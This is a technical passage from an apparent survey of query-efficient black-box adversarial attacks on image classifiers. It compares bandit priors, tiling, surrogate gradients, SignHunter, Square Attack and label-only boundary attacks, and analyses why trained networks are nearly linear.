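The second prior is the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so the attacker doesn't need to measure them separately. Ilyas and colleagues divide the image into square tiles of k by k pixels and give each tile one value per colour channel. This reduces the number of values the attacker has to learn by a factor of k², which is 36 in their attacks, where k = 6.

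They tested the idea by averaging the true gradient over each tile and measuring the cosine between the averaged gradient and the original. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the cosine stayed fairly high even for large tiles. Call this cosine A. Averaging over tiles is a projection onto a subspace, so A² is the share ρ of the gradient's squared length that the tiles can represent. By the earlier formula for noise in a subspace, tiling multiplies the alignment of a small number of probes by

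√(ρ·d/m) = A·k

where m is the number of tile values. Tiling therefore helps whenever A is above 1/k, which for six-pixel tiles is only 0.17.

We can estimate A from an experiment by Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. They ran the same random-probe attack without tiling and with a grid of 50 by 50 tiles. On ResNet-50, tiling reduced the average number of queries from 673 to 429. Every step had the same length, so on a linear margin the number of queries is inversely proportional to the alignment of a step. The ratio of 1.57 then gives a cosine A of about 0.35 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The same calculation gives 0.45 for VGG-16 and 0.24 for Inception v3. These values are rough because they come from averages over many images and the steps were long enough for curvature to matter.

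The running example has 7,500 tile values, so an attacker with 10,000 queries can measure the slope along every tile. The alignment is then A = 0.35, and the perturbation needs a length of 2.9, compared with 3.9 for the best method that uses no knowledge of images. Further queries within the tiles would not improve the alignment.

An attacker with fewer queries averages random probes. Cheng and colleagues derive a squared alignment of A²q/(m + q − 1) for q tiled probes. For 1,000 probes, this gives a length of 8.3, compared with 12.3 without tiles.

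Tiling is also useful outside the bandit framework. In *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) used tiles without estimating a gradient. They found that convolutional networks are not robust to a single draw of random tiled noise if the tiles are the right size, as the formula for confined noise would predict. They then improved the noise with evolution strategies, which are random searches that adjust the distribution they draw from. On Inception v3, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with an average of 630 queries.

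Ilyas and colleagues also looked for a much more useful prior. If a few large components made up most of the gradient, an attacker could use compressive sensing to recover it from far fewer measurements. They checked the gradients of 5,000 images as pixels, as wavelets and in a basis fitted to data, and found no significant concentration in any of these representations.

### What each prior contributed

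Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The average query counts include only successful attacks, so a method that succeeds on harder images can have a higher average. The last column avoids this problem by using only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Budget and attack | Average queries | Failures | Average where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
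| l-infinity, time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| l-infinity, time and tiling priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| l2, NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| l2, time prior | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| l2, time and tiling priors | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

The gains stated in the paper's text are mostly larger than those in its table. According to the text, the full attack fails six times less often than NES under l-infinity and three times less often under l2, but the table gives ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. On the images where NES succeeded, the text reports 2.5 times fewer queries under l-infinity and 5 times fewer under l2, while the table gives 2.5 and 2.9.

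Under l-infinity, the time prior roughly halved the failures and saved 30% of the queries on the images where NES succeeded. Adding tiles saved another 42%. Under l2, the time prior reduced failures by only four percentage points and saved 18% of the queries. Adding tiles then halved the failures and saved 59%.

The limit on the perturbation may explain why the record of earlier estimates helped more under l-infinity. NES stores its old measurements in the perturbation and loses them when it hits the limit. If the limit is 0.05 and each NES step moves every colour value up or down by 0.01, a value has only 11 possible positions and often reaches the ends. If each step moves a value in the right direction by an average of b positions, then for small b the value settles at an average of 20b positions from the centre in that direction, a change of 0.2b.

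An attacker with a separate record can add up T steps' worth of measurements before choosing a sign, which raises the average from b to about b√T. Moving every value by the full 0.05 then gives an average change of 0.05·b√T. This equals the NES change when T = 16. So on a linear margin, the NES perturbation never holds more than about 16 steps' worth of information, or 1,600 queries at 100 per step, while the record keeps the information from every step.

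Under l2, NES used steps of 0.3 with ten queries each. With a limit of 4, a similar calculation gives about 700 steps, or 7,000 queries. Few attacks lasted long enough to lose much information from earlier estimates, so keeping a separate record of them could add little.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which used an l2 budget, are consistent with this. On Inception v3, their tiled probes needed 910 queries without a running record, while the bandit attack with both priors needed 874 and failed more often.

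Results on other networks were less consistent. Ilyas and colleagues used the settings they had tuned for Inception v3 on every network. On VGG16 under l2, the bandit attack with both priors failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%. The cause is more likely to be the record of earlier estimates, or its settings, than the tiles. Cheng and colleagues also found that bandit attacks failed more often than NES on VGG16, with or without tiles, while their tiled probes without a record succeeded on every image.

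### What bandit theory does not guarantee

Bandit theory measures success by regret, the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Flaxman and colleagues prove that their method's expected regret grows no faster than n^(5/6) over n rounds, or n^(3/4) if there is a limit on how steeply the losses can change. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but this does not guarantee that an attack will succeed.

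The theorem assumes that the sequence of cost functions doesn't react to the player's choices, but in the attack each choice moves the image, and the new image has a different gradient. When the allowed actions form a ball, the theorem also requires the number of rounds, n, to be at least (3d/2)², which is about 50 billion in the running example. An attacker who makes two queries per round can do much better than this bound, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

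The comparison with a single fixed action is a problem too. If the gradient turns a lot during the attack, no fixed guess is good, and the attacker can match the best one without making progress. Flaxman and colleagues mention a stronger result for players who see the full gradient. It compares them with a sequence of changing actions z₁, z₂, …, and the regret is at most proportional to

√(n·(1 + total distance between successive z's))

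They suggest that the bound may extend to the bandit setting, but it would not help here even if it did. Gradients with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart after scaling to length 1, so the total distance, and with it the bound, grows in proportion to n. The bound then no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks.

### Surrogate gradients and other later priors

An attacker can compute the gradient of a transfer attack's substitute network, also called a surrogate, without querying the target. Cheng and colleagues use this gradient as a prior in an attack called P-RGF, which biases its random probes towards the gradient rather than relying entirely on the surrogate, as a pure transfer attack does.

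Even a poor surrogate helps. If its gradient has a cosine of α with the true one, it is as useful as about α²·d random probes. In the running example, where d = 150,528, a cosine of 0.1 is as useful as about 1,500 queries. Cheng and colleagues derive how far to tilt the probes toward the surrogate's gradient for a given α and number of probes. With 50 probes per step and the same d, the best choice under their formula is to use the surrogate's gradient alone once α is above 0.026.

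The attacker has to estimate α, which is the slope along the surrogate's gradient divided by the true gradient's length. One query measures the slope. The attacker estimates the length from the slopes along ten random unit directions, because the average squared slope is about ‖g‖²/d. The attack repeats the length estimate only every ten steps.

The table shows the average number of queries in successful attacks under an l2 budget of √(0.001·d), which is about 16 for Inception v3. This budget is very loose, so these counts are not comparable with those in the previous table. The surrogate was ResNet-152.

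| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,718 | 1,081 | 969 |
| Bandit, time prior | 1,560 | 584 | 1,076 |
| Bandit, time and tiling priors | 874 | 278 | 512 |
| AutoZOOM | 2,443 | 1,589 | 2,065 |
| Random probes | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random probes with tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Random probes with surrogate | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Random probes with both | 649 | 250 | 232 |

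The surrogate helped most on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family of networks as the surrogate. It also helped more at the start of an attack than later, because its gradient became less similar to the target's as the attack changed the image. Tiles and surrogate gradients worked well together, as expected, since they provide different information.

AutoZOOM's autoencoder is a learned prior. In this comparison, the attack needed more queries than random probes with no prior, and on Inception v3 it failed on 14.6% of images, compared with 2.3% for the random probes. A learned search space may not contain much of the gradient. Meunier and colleagues add that the attacker needs a suitable set of images to train the autoencoder, which may be unrealistic in some cases.

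ZoAR, Qiu and colleagues' estimator that reuses old probes, drops each probe after a fixed number of steps. This avoids part of the problem with gradients that turn, because an old gradient can distort the estimate only for that long. If the gradient turned in a new random direction at every step, with a cosine of 0.9 between successive gradients, keeping each probe for about 12 steps would be best.

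### Later comparisons

The largest comparison, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), supports using surrogate gradients. It implemented 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MCG ranked first among the score-based methods. MCG, P-RGF and two other attacks that use surrogates needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations than the rest. These attacks start with a trained network for the same task, so the comparison doesn't show that they make better use of each query.

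For attackers without a surrogate, the bandit method's advantage over NES looks smaller than it first did. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) repeated the l-infinity test on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and the recommended settings. On Inception v3, the bandit attack failed on 8.4% of images and NES on 13.2%. NES therefore failed 1.6 times as often, compared with 4.8 times in the original results. The bandit attack averaged 1,339 queries and NES 1,763.

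Wang also tested ZO-signSGD, which estimates the gradient from random probes and changes each pixel according to the gradient's sign. On Inception v3, it averaged 927 queries, fewer than the bandit attack, but failed slightly more often. Square Attack, a random search that changes one square patch of pixels at a time and estimates no gradient, did far better than any of them. It failed on 0.5% of the images and averaged 217 queries.

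## Large-step search and attacks that see only the label

Square Attack, which beat the bandit attack by a wide margin in Wang's tests, takes large steps. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, its first query changes nearly every colour value by the full 0.05, which moves the image more than a hundred times the typical adversarial distance. The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the score that far away, so the success of such attacks raises the question of whether black-box attacks need local linearity.

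### Searching the corners of the budget

An l-infinity budget of e confines the perturbation to a cube. At a corner of the cube, every colour value has changed by exactly e or −e. A linear function on a cube has its lowest value at a corner. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign attack in small steps, using the true gradient. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, found that PGD's perturbations also end up mostly at corners, so they searched only the corners and estimated no gradient.

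For an ImageNet picture, their attack starts with 192 large blocks (an 8 by 8 grid in each of three colour channels). The attacker measures how much the loss rises when one block switches from −e to e, makes the switches that raise it most, and then checks whether switching any block back would raise it further. Each block then splits into four and the search continues on the finer grid. With e = 0.05, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 98.5% of 10,000 ImageNet images. It took 722 queries on average, compared with 1,030 for the bandit attack and 1,660 for NES. The median was 237, so the typical attack ended on the coarsest grid or soon after.

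This search needs less than an accurate gradient. Suppose that the effects of changing different coordinates simply add up:

f(x + v) = f(x) + h₁(v₁) + h₂(v₂) + … + h_d(v_d)

Each h can be any curve. At a corner, vᵢ is either −e or e, so only the two values hᵢ(−e) and hᵢ(e) matter, and a straight line passes through both. An additive function is therefore exactly linear on the corners, with the slope

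(hᵢ(e) − hᵢ(−e))/(2e)

This is the average slope across the whole budget. The slope at the original image can differ in size or even in sign without misleading the attacker. A corner search fails only when blocks interact so strongly that a switch that helped earlier becomes harmful.

Moon and colleagues assume approximate submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that switching a block to e should gain less when more of the other blocks are already at e. Additivity is the special case in which the gain stays the same. They give a two-coordinate example where submodularity fails, because the gain from the second switch rises from 0.57 to 1.43 once the first is in place. The score in that example is exactly linear, so the increase comes entirely from the logistic loss applied to it, and an attacker who used the margin instead would see equal gains.

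The order of the tests also matters. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) tests each coordinate separately, starting from the current image, and then sets all of them at once. This finds the best corner of a linear function in one pass, but on a real network the changes can interfere with each other, so the attack repeats the pass from the new image. Moon and colleagues instead test each switch with the earlier ones already in place.

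### SignHunter and the number of blocks an attacker needs

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which also searches corners. It starts with a guess at the sign of every coordinate and flips all the signs. If the loss falls, it undoes the flip. It then does the same with each half of the coordinates, each quarter, and so on.

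On a linear margin, we can calculate how many blocks it needs. If the initial signs are random and the gradient is spread evenly, each of k blocks affects the margin by about 0.80·e·‖g‖/√k on average. Choosing the better sign for every block lowers the margin by about 0.80·e·√k·‖g‖. This equals the drop needed, r*·‖g‖, when

k ≈ (r*/(0.80·e))²

With e = 0.05 and an adversarial distance of 0.15, k is about 14, whatever the size of the image. The attack should then succeed in fewer than 30 queries, including those for larger blocks. For distances of 0.11 to 0.17, it should take about 15 to 36 queries. In the Square Attack paper's tests with the same e, SignHunter's median was 39 queries on ResNet-50, 43 on VGG-16 and 95 on Inception v3. The formula's estimate is close for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but too low by a factor of about three for Inception v3.

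SignHunter gets no more information per query than random probes. On a linear margin, the effect of a block is the sum of the effects of its two halves, so once the block and one half have been measured, the other half can be found by subtraction. SignHunter tests both halves anyway, so it needs about twice as many queries as one-sided probes to reach the same drop. NES is slower than SignHunter in practice because of its settings. With steps of 0.01 and 100 queries per step, it needs 500 queries to reach the edge of a budget of 0.05. SignHunter starts at the edge, so each of its queries is also a full-size attempt to fool the network.

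The attack may also benefit from image structure, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say it uses no prior. In their pseudocode, every sign appears to start positive. If the software also stores the image row by row, a block is a run of neighbouring pixels that all change in the same direction, much like a tile.

SignHunter provably does at least as well as the one-step sign attack once it has tested blocks of every size, which takes more than half a million queries for Inception v3. The proof also assumes that the measured differences approximate the slopes well. Because the attack measures these differences over the full perturbation budget, the proof assumes linearity at the distance where it is most doubtful.

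The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On CIFAR-10 under an l2 budget, SignHunter failed on 21% of images, while the one-step sign attack failed on 32% even though it had the true gradient. SignHunter's successful attacks averaged 692 queries, far fewer than the 6,144 it would need to test every sign. Estimating the signs of the gradient at the original image would be unlikely to beat using the exact signs. SignHunter can beat them because it tests each flip at the perturbation's full size.

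Even so, restricting the search to changes of equal size is a disadvantage under an l2 budget. SignHunter never tries the many other perturbations of the same length, including ones that concentrate on a few pixels. On ImageNet with an l2 budget, the bandit attack was more efficient than SignHunter at success rates above about 35%.

### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made the search random again. Under an l-infinity budget of e, the attack runs as follows:

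1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, choose e or −e at random. Query the result and record the margin.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick e or −e at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
3. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and query the new image. If the margin fell, keep the square. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
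4. Return to step 2 with a square of the scheduled size, and stop when the label changes.

Square Attack starts with squares that cover 5% of the image's area. With a limit of 10,000 queries, this area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times after that. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18 and eventually 3. Unlike SimBA, which never reuses a direction, Square Attack can overwrite an earlier change that turned out badly.

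Even the last steps are fairly large. Switching a value from −e to e changes it by 2e, which is 0.1 here. If every value in a 3 by 3 square switches, the image moves an l2 distance of 0.52, about three times the typical adversarial distance. The first squares can move it by up to 8.7.

The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet images with e = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell lists the attack's failure rate, then the average and median number of queries.

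| Network | Bandit, time and tiling priors | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.3%; 197; 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.0%; 73; 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0%; 394; 36 | 0.3%; 95; 43 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |

SignHunter was the closest competitor by average queries, but it needed 1.8 to 3 times as many as Square Attack. The bandit results are better than those originally published because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in the published code, which chose the test images by running the network on wrongly scaled inputs. Under l2, the fix reduced the bandit attack's failure rate on VGG-16 from 17.2% to 10.2%, so some of its original failure rate on that network came from the software error rather than a weakness of the running record.

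The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. A linear margin against a single rival class can't explain this. The stripe pattern and its negative are equally likely, and at most one of them can lower a linear margin, so a random pattern must succeed less than half the time. Either the network responds to stripes in a strongly nonlinear way, or the many other classes give the pattern several boundaries to cross. Procedural noise, which also fools networks without feedback, is puzzling for the same reason.

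Under an l2 budget, the attacker can enlarge the perturbation in one part of the image only by shrinking it in another. The l2 version of Square Attack erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed budget in a second. Its advantage is smaller under this budget. On the images where the bandit attack and the low-frequency version of SimBA also succeeded, Square Attack averaged 217 to 352 queries, compared with 421 to 647 for SimBA.

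### Why squares help

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time on ResNet-50. None of the versions failed on any image.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
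| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The first row tests the linear account because this version doesn't use image structure. If the margin were linear, an adversarial distance of 0.15 would take about 40 queries by my rough calculation, which allows for the shrinking steps and for changes that undo earlier gains. The actual median was 132, so the margin falls more slowly at this distance than the original gradient predicts. The same was true in the one-step experiment with 20% of the signs correct.

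Using one sign per channel within a square works for the same reason tiling does. If the gradient has the same sign and size throughout an h-by-h-pixel square, equal signs make all h² contributions add up, while random signs leave a total of only about h. When h is 50, the first total is about 50 times the second. In practice, using one sign cut the queries by only about half, from 153 to 73, because real gradients vary a lot within a square.

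The effect of the shape is harder to explain with a linear margin. When every sign is independent, the average effect of an early step depends on how much of the gradient's length lies under the changed pixels. Scattered pixels should do at least as well as a square on this measure, yet squares reduced the average from 401 queries to 153. Most of this gain probably comes from nonlinearity. Squares also cover the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, more often than the edges, but this can account for only a modest part of the gain.

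Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that convolution explains why square-shaped changes work well. The first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters at every position, and a filter's output can change most when all of its input pixels change. They prove that, for a fixed number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete filter positions. A 50 by 50 square contains 2,304 positions for a 3 by 3 filter, while 2,500 scattered pixels contain almost none.

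The same argument is much weaker when squares are compared with rectangles. A rectangle of 25 by 100 pixels holds 2,254 positions, only 2% fewer than a square of the same area. The attacker in the experiment also drew each rectangle's two side lengths independently, so the areas varied widely, and the rectangles' higher query count may reflect bad sizes more than bad shapes. Wang also found that size matters, since changing 16 squares at once instead of one raised the average on ResNet-50 from 78 queries to 194.

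### What the convergence theorem covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. It assumes that the function being minimised has a finite smoothness constant L and that the random step δ averages to zero. There are two further conditions, in which γ is the step size and C and C′ are positive constants:

average of ‖δ‖² ≤ C·γ²

average of |δ·v| ≥ C′·γ·‖v‖ for every vector v

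The first condition limits the length of the steps. The second requires them to have some alignment with every possible gradient. Since the attacker keeps a step only if the function falls, the expected drop is at least

C′·γ·‖g‖/2 − L·C·γ²/2

This is the familiar trade-off between a linear gain and a curvature penalty. If the search takes T steps with γ proportional to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient length over those steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Like the earlier result for nonconvex functions, this result doesn't guarantee a successful attack. It also doesn't account for the perturbation budget or cover networks with sharp corners between their linear pieces.

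Square Attack does not meet the second condition. Take a checkerboard pattern v whose entries alternate between 1 and −1. A 2 by 2 square with one sign per channel always covers two of each, so δ·v = 0 for every step. If the gradient were a checkerboard, the attack would never detect it. (The paper's appendix gives the exponent in the pattern as the product of the row and column numbers. It has to be their sum for the terms to cancel.)

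The proof works for a variant that draws a separate sign for each pixel in the square, so that some of its steps align with any gradient, even a checkerboard. In the ablation on ResNet-50, this variant averaged 153 queries, about twice as many as the standard attack and more than SignHunter's 129, although its median of 15 was lower than SignHunter's 39. The variant is slower than the standard attack because it uses queries on patterns that real gradients seldom resemble. Low-frequency noise involves the same tradeoff, since the attacker gives up some directions to search the others faster.

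### Finding the boundary's direction from labels

A label-only attacker sees no change in the output until the image crosses the decision boundary. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and tries to bring it closer to the original. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this by rejection sampling. It proposes a small random move near the boundary, keeps it if the image is still misclassified, and adjusts the step size as it goes. The final perturbations were about as small as those from attacks that used the gradient, but early label-only methods needed up to a million queries per image, according to Moon and colleagues.

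*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) instead estimates which way the boundary faces. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack first adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then uses a binary search between the noisy and original images to find a point on the boundary. It estimates the boundary's direction from random probes around that point, uses this direction to move the image, and searches for the boundary again. In the comparisons that *Back in Black* summarises, the attack found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries.

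Suppose the boundary is flat near the point the attacker has found, and let n be its normal, the unit vector perpendicular to it on the wrong-class side. Each probe adds a short random displacement δu. Record yᵢ = 1 if the network gets the displaced image wrong and yᵢ = −1 if it gets it right. On a flat boundary, yᵢ is the sign of n·uᵢ, and the average

n̂ = (1/k)·Σ yᵢ·uᵢ

points along n in expectation. Its alignment with n is

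alignment ≈ √(2k/(πd)) when k is much smaller than d

An attacker who sees scores gets √(k/d) from the same number of probes. To match this, an attacker who sees only the label needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many probes. The label-only attacker has the same information as a score-based attacker who uses only the sign of each change in score.

In the running example, where the boundary is exactly flat, noise of length 167 changes the label 1% of the time, so the attacker needs about 100 queries to find a starting point. The binary search takes about 12 more if the probes have length 1. The remaining 9,900 or so queries give an alignment of 0.20, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length 5.0, compared with 4.0 for an attacker who sees the score and uses one-sided probes.

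Real boundaries make the task harder because the first boundary point is far from the original image, at more than a hundred times the adversarial distance. The boundary there may face a different way or belong to another class, so the attacker has to estimate the direction again in each round while moving closer. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) calculates how best to divide the queries between rounds.

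### A flat boundary is enough

A label-only attack doesn't require the score to be linear. Cubing a linear margin makes the score nonlinear but leaves every label the same, so the attack would proceed exactly as before.

The boundary does have to be nearly flat over the length of a probe. A probe of length s typically moves s/√d towards or away from a flat boundary. If the boundary is part of a sphere of radius R, it bends by about s²/(2R) over the same distance. The labels mostly show the direction of the normal if the bend is the smaller of the two, which requires

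R > s·√d/2

For probes of length 1 in the running example, R must exceed 194. If the boundary bends more sharply, almost all the probes return the same label and the attacker learns little. Shorter probes reduce this problem, but the attacker must then locate the boundary more precisely.

A sphere is the worst case because it bends the same way in every direction. When a boundary bends one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, the effects partly cancel, as they do on the score surface. GeoDA therefore relies on the observation that decision boundaries near images usually have small *mean* curvature, which still allows a few sharply curved directions. Noise tests on VGG-19 by Franceschi and colleagues support this, finding a nearly flat boundary at even greater distances.

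An attacker can also compare two directions without locating the boundary precisely. *ADBA* (2024) tries both at the same distance from the original image, and if only one fools the network, that direction is better. If the boundary is flat, a direction with alignment a crosses it at distance r*/a, so the test picks the better-aligned direction whenever the chosen distance lies between the two crossings. The test takes two queries, whereas finding both crossings by binary search would take many more.

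### Which attacks need the fewest queries

The BlackboxBench comparison by Zheng and colleagues covers work published from 2017 to 2023. Among score-based methods, attacks that use a surrogate did best. Of those without one, Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best of the attacks that the benchmark classes as gradient estimation. Among label-only attacks, CISA, which also uses a surrogate, had the highest success rate and lowest average query count in all four settings, which paired an l2 or l-infinity budget with the goal of producing either any wrong class or a chosen one.

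The best method for a label-only attacker without a surrogate may depend on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In untargeted l-infinity attacks on ResNet-50, random searches needed clearly fewer queries than attacks that estimated the direction of the decision boundary. RayS was the best of these searches. Similarly, in score-based attacks, large changes to blocks of pixels are particularly effective under l-infinity.

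Vision transformers are harder to attack than some older convolutional networks. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, and for most attacks this ratio was higher on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 or VGG-19. But it was also higher on ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, so attention is unlikely to be the main reason. Inception v3, an older network, was about as hard as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T for some attacks, including the bandit attack and the block search by Moon and colleagues.

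Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the decision boundaries. On two-dimensional slices through three images, the boundaries of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 look fragmented, while those of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T look smoother. Distance to the boundary is a more plausible explanation than flatness, which on its own should make the smoother networks easier to attack. A fragmented boundary is more likely to have a piece close to any given image. The benchmark's results for individual images also suggest that distance matters, since the images that needed the most queries were usually far from the boundary.

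## How linear trained networks are, and why

The attacks suggest that trained networks are close to linear over short distances. Successive gradients in NES attacks had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and SimBA found a step, forward or backward, that helped the attack along 98% of low-frequency directions but only 73% of pixel directions. The networks' architecture partly explains why functions with millions of weights change so evenly.

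### Small pieces and a slowly turning gradient

Most convolutional classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are an exactly linear function of the image. The input space divides into pieces, one for each on-off pattern, and the gradient of each logit is constant within a piece. The pieces can be tiny, so an attacker cares mainly about how much the gradient changes from one piece to the next.

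For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, we can calculate the chance that a given unit switches when the image moves a distance R in a random direction. The chance is the angle between the old and new image vectors divided by 180 degrees. If the image vector has length √d, so that a typical coordinate has size 1, this is about R/(π√d). For d = 150,528 and R = 1, it is 0.08%.

If the layer has a million units, about 820 of them switch along the way, so the image passes through about 820 linear pieces. But the gradient is a sum over the active units, and more than 99.9% of its terms stay the same, so it turns by only about 2.3 degrees. A network can stay nearly linear across hundreds of pieces if each crossing changes the gradient this little. The number of pieces a one-step attack crosses is therefore not enough to rule out the linear explanation, although *Computing Linear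 Restrictions of Neural Networks* rejected it for that reason.

### Gradient shattering

Depth can make the gradient less stable. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built random networks with 200 units per layer that turn one number into another, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The slope changed gradually from one input to the next with one hidden layer, but looked like white noise with 24.

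Their theorem for plain networks applies to two inputs that each activate half the units in every layer, with a quarter of the units active for both. The correlation between the two inputs' gradients halves with every layer, so after L layers it is 1/2^L, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve much more of the correlation. ResNets use them together with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard range. In such a network with L layers, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1.

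An attacker compares inputs that are much closer together than the theorem's two inputs, which share active units only as often as they would by chance. If only a fraction p of the units switch in each of L layers, the same argument gives a correlation of (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.08% in every layer, the correlation is still 0.96 after 50 layers, although p could be larger in deep layers.

The experiment with 256 inputs does compare neighbours, but they are 0.016 apart, more than 1% of a typical input's norm. An adversarial distance of 0.15 is less than 0.1% of a large photograph's norm. Balduzzi and colleagues also studied untrained networks and expected training to reduce shattering. So their results don't conflict with the stable gradients that attackers see in trained networks.

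### Why random networks are nearly linear

Take a purely linear score w·x whose weight vector w points in a random direction. In high dimension, w is nearly perpendicular to x, so the score is only about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d in size. Dividing by the gradient's length ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary:

r* ≈ ‖x‖/√d

This is the typical size of a single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is roughly 0.25 to 0.5, depending on whether the software first subtracts the average colour. Brendel and colleagues found median distances of the same order, 0.11 to 0.17, on trained networks.

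Several theorems extend this scaling to random networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the gradient has at least a certain length throughout a small ball around the image. An attacker who follows it therefore changes the output's sign after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof needs the attacker to take many small steps because the gradient may change direction along the way.

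Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough for a network with k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k)·Σ aᵢ·ψ(wᵢ·x)

Here ψ is the response of a unit, each aᵢ is randomly 1 or −1, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. If ψ is smooth and x has length √d, three facts hold with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms:

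- the output f(x) is at most about 1 in size
- the gradient has a length of about 1
- the curvature of f in any direction is at most about 1/√d

The third fact is the least obvious. The curvature along a fixed direction u is a sum of k terms, each containing (wᵢ·u)², which is about 1/d. The terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and dividing by √k leaves a total of about 1/d. The curvature in the worst direction is about √d times larger, but at about 1/√d it is still small.

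If the network were linear, a suitable gradient step would change its output by −2f(x), from f(x) to −f(x). The actual change differs from −2f(x) by at most 2|f(x)| times the gradient's relative change along the path, so the output changes sign as long as the gradient changes by less than half its length. A step of length 2 changes the gradient by about 2/√d of its length, or 0.5% for d = 150,528. The gradient stays nearly constant over any distance much shorter than √d, the length of the image as a vector.

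This also helps random attacks, because the curvature bound applies in every direction. In the running example, SimBA needs a perturbation of length 6. With L = 1/√d, the error in the first-order prediction is at most 6²/(2 × 388), or 0.05, compared with a predicted drop of 1. Noise without feedback needs a perturbation of length 101, for which the worst-case error is 13, too large for the bound to be useful. However, the typical curvature along a random direction is 1/d, which would cause an error of only 0.03.

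### Width and depth conditions

A ReLU network's gradient jumps when a hidden unit switches on or off, so Bubeck and colleagues count the units that can switch. A small change to the input, aimed at the units closest to switching, can switch a number of them comparable to d, the number of input coordinates. The proof therefore requires many more hidden units than input coordinates, so that the units that switch contribute little to the gradient.

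Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). They write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer. Each term multiplies the effect of the earlier layers, the units that switched in that layer and the effect of the later layers. The sum stays small if few units switch and no layer stretches the displacement too much. A narrow layer makes this easier to prove because it maps all nearby images into fewer dimensions, which leaves fewer cases to check.

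*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on the width. It proves only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the one-step attack but doesn't cover an attacker who steps in random directions.

| Theorem | Networks | Width | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer far narrower than the one before | The gradient stays long, so many small steps succeed |
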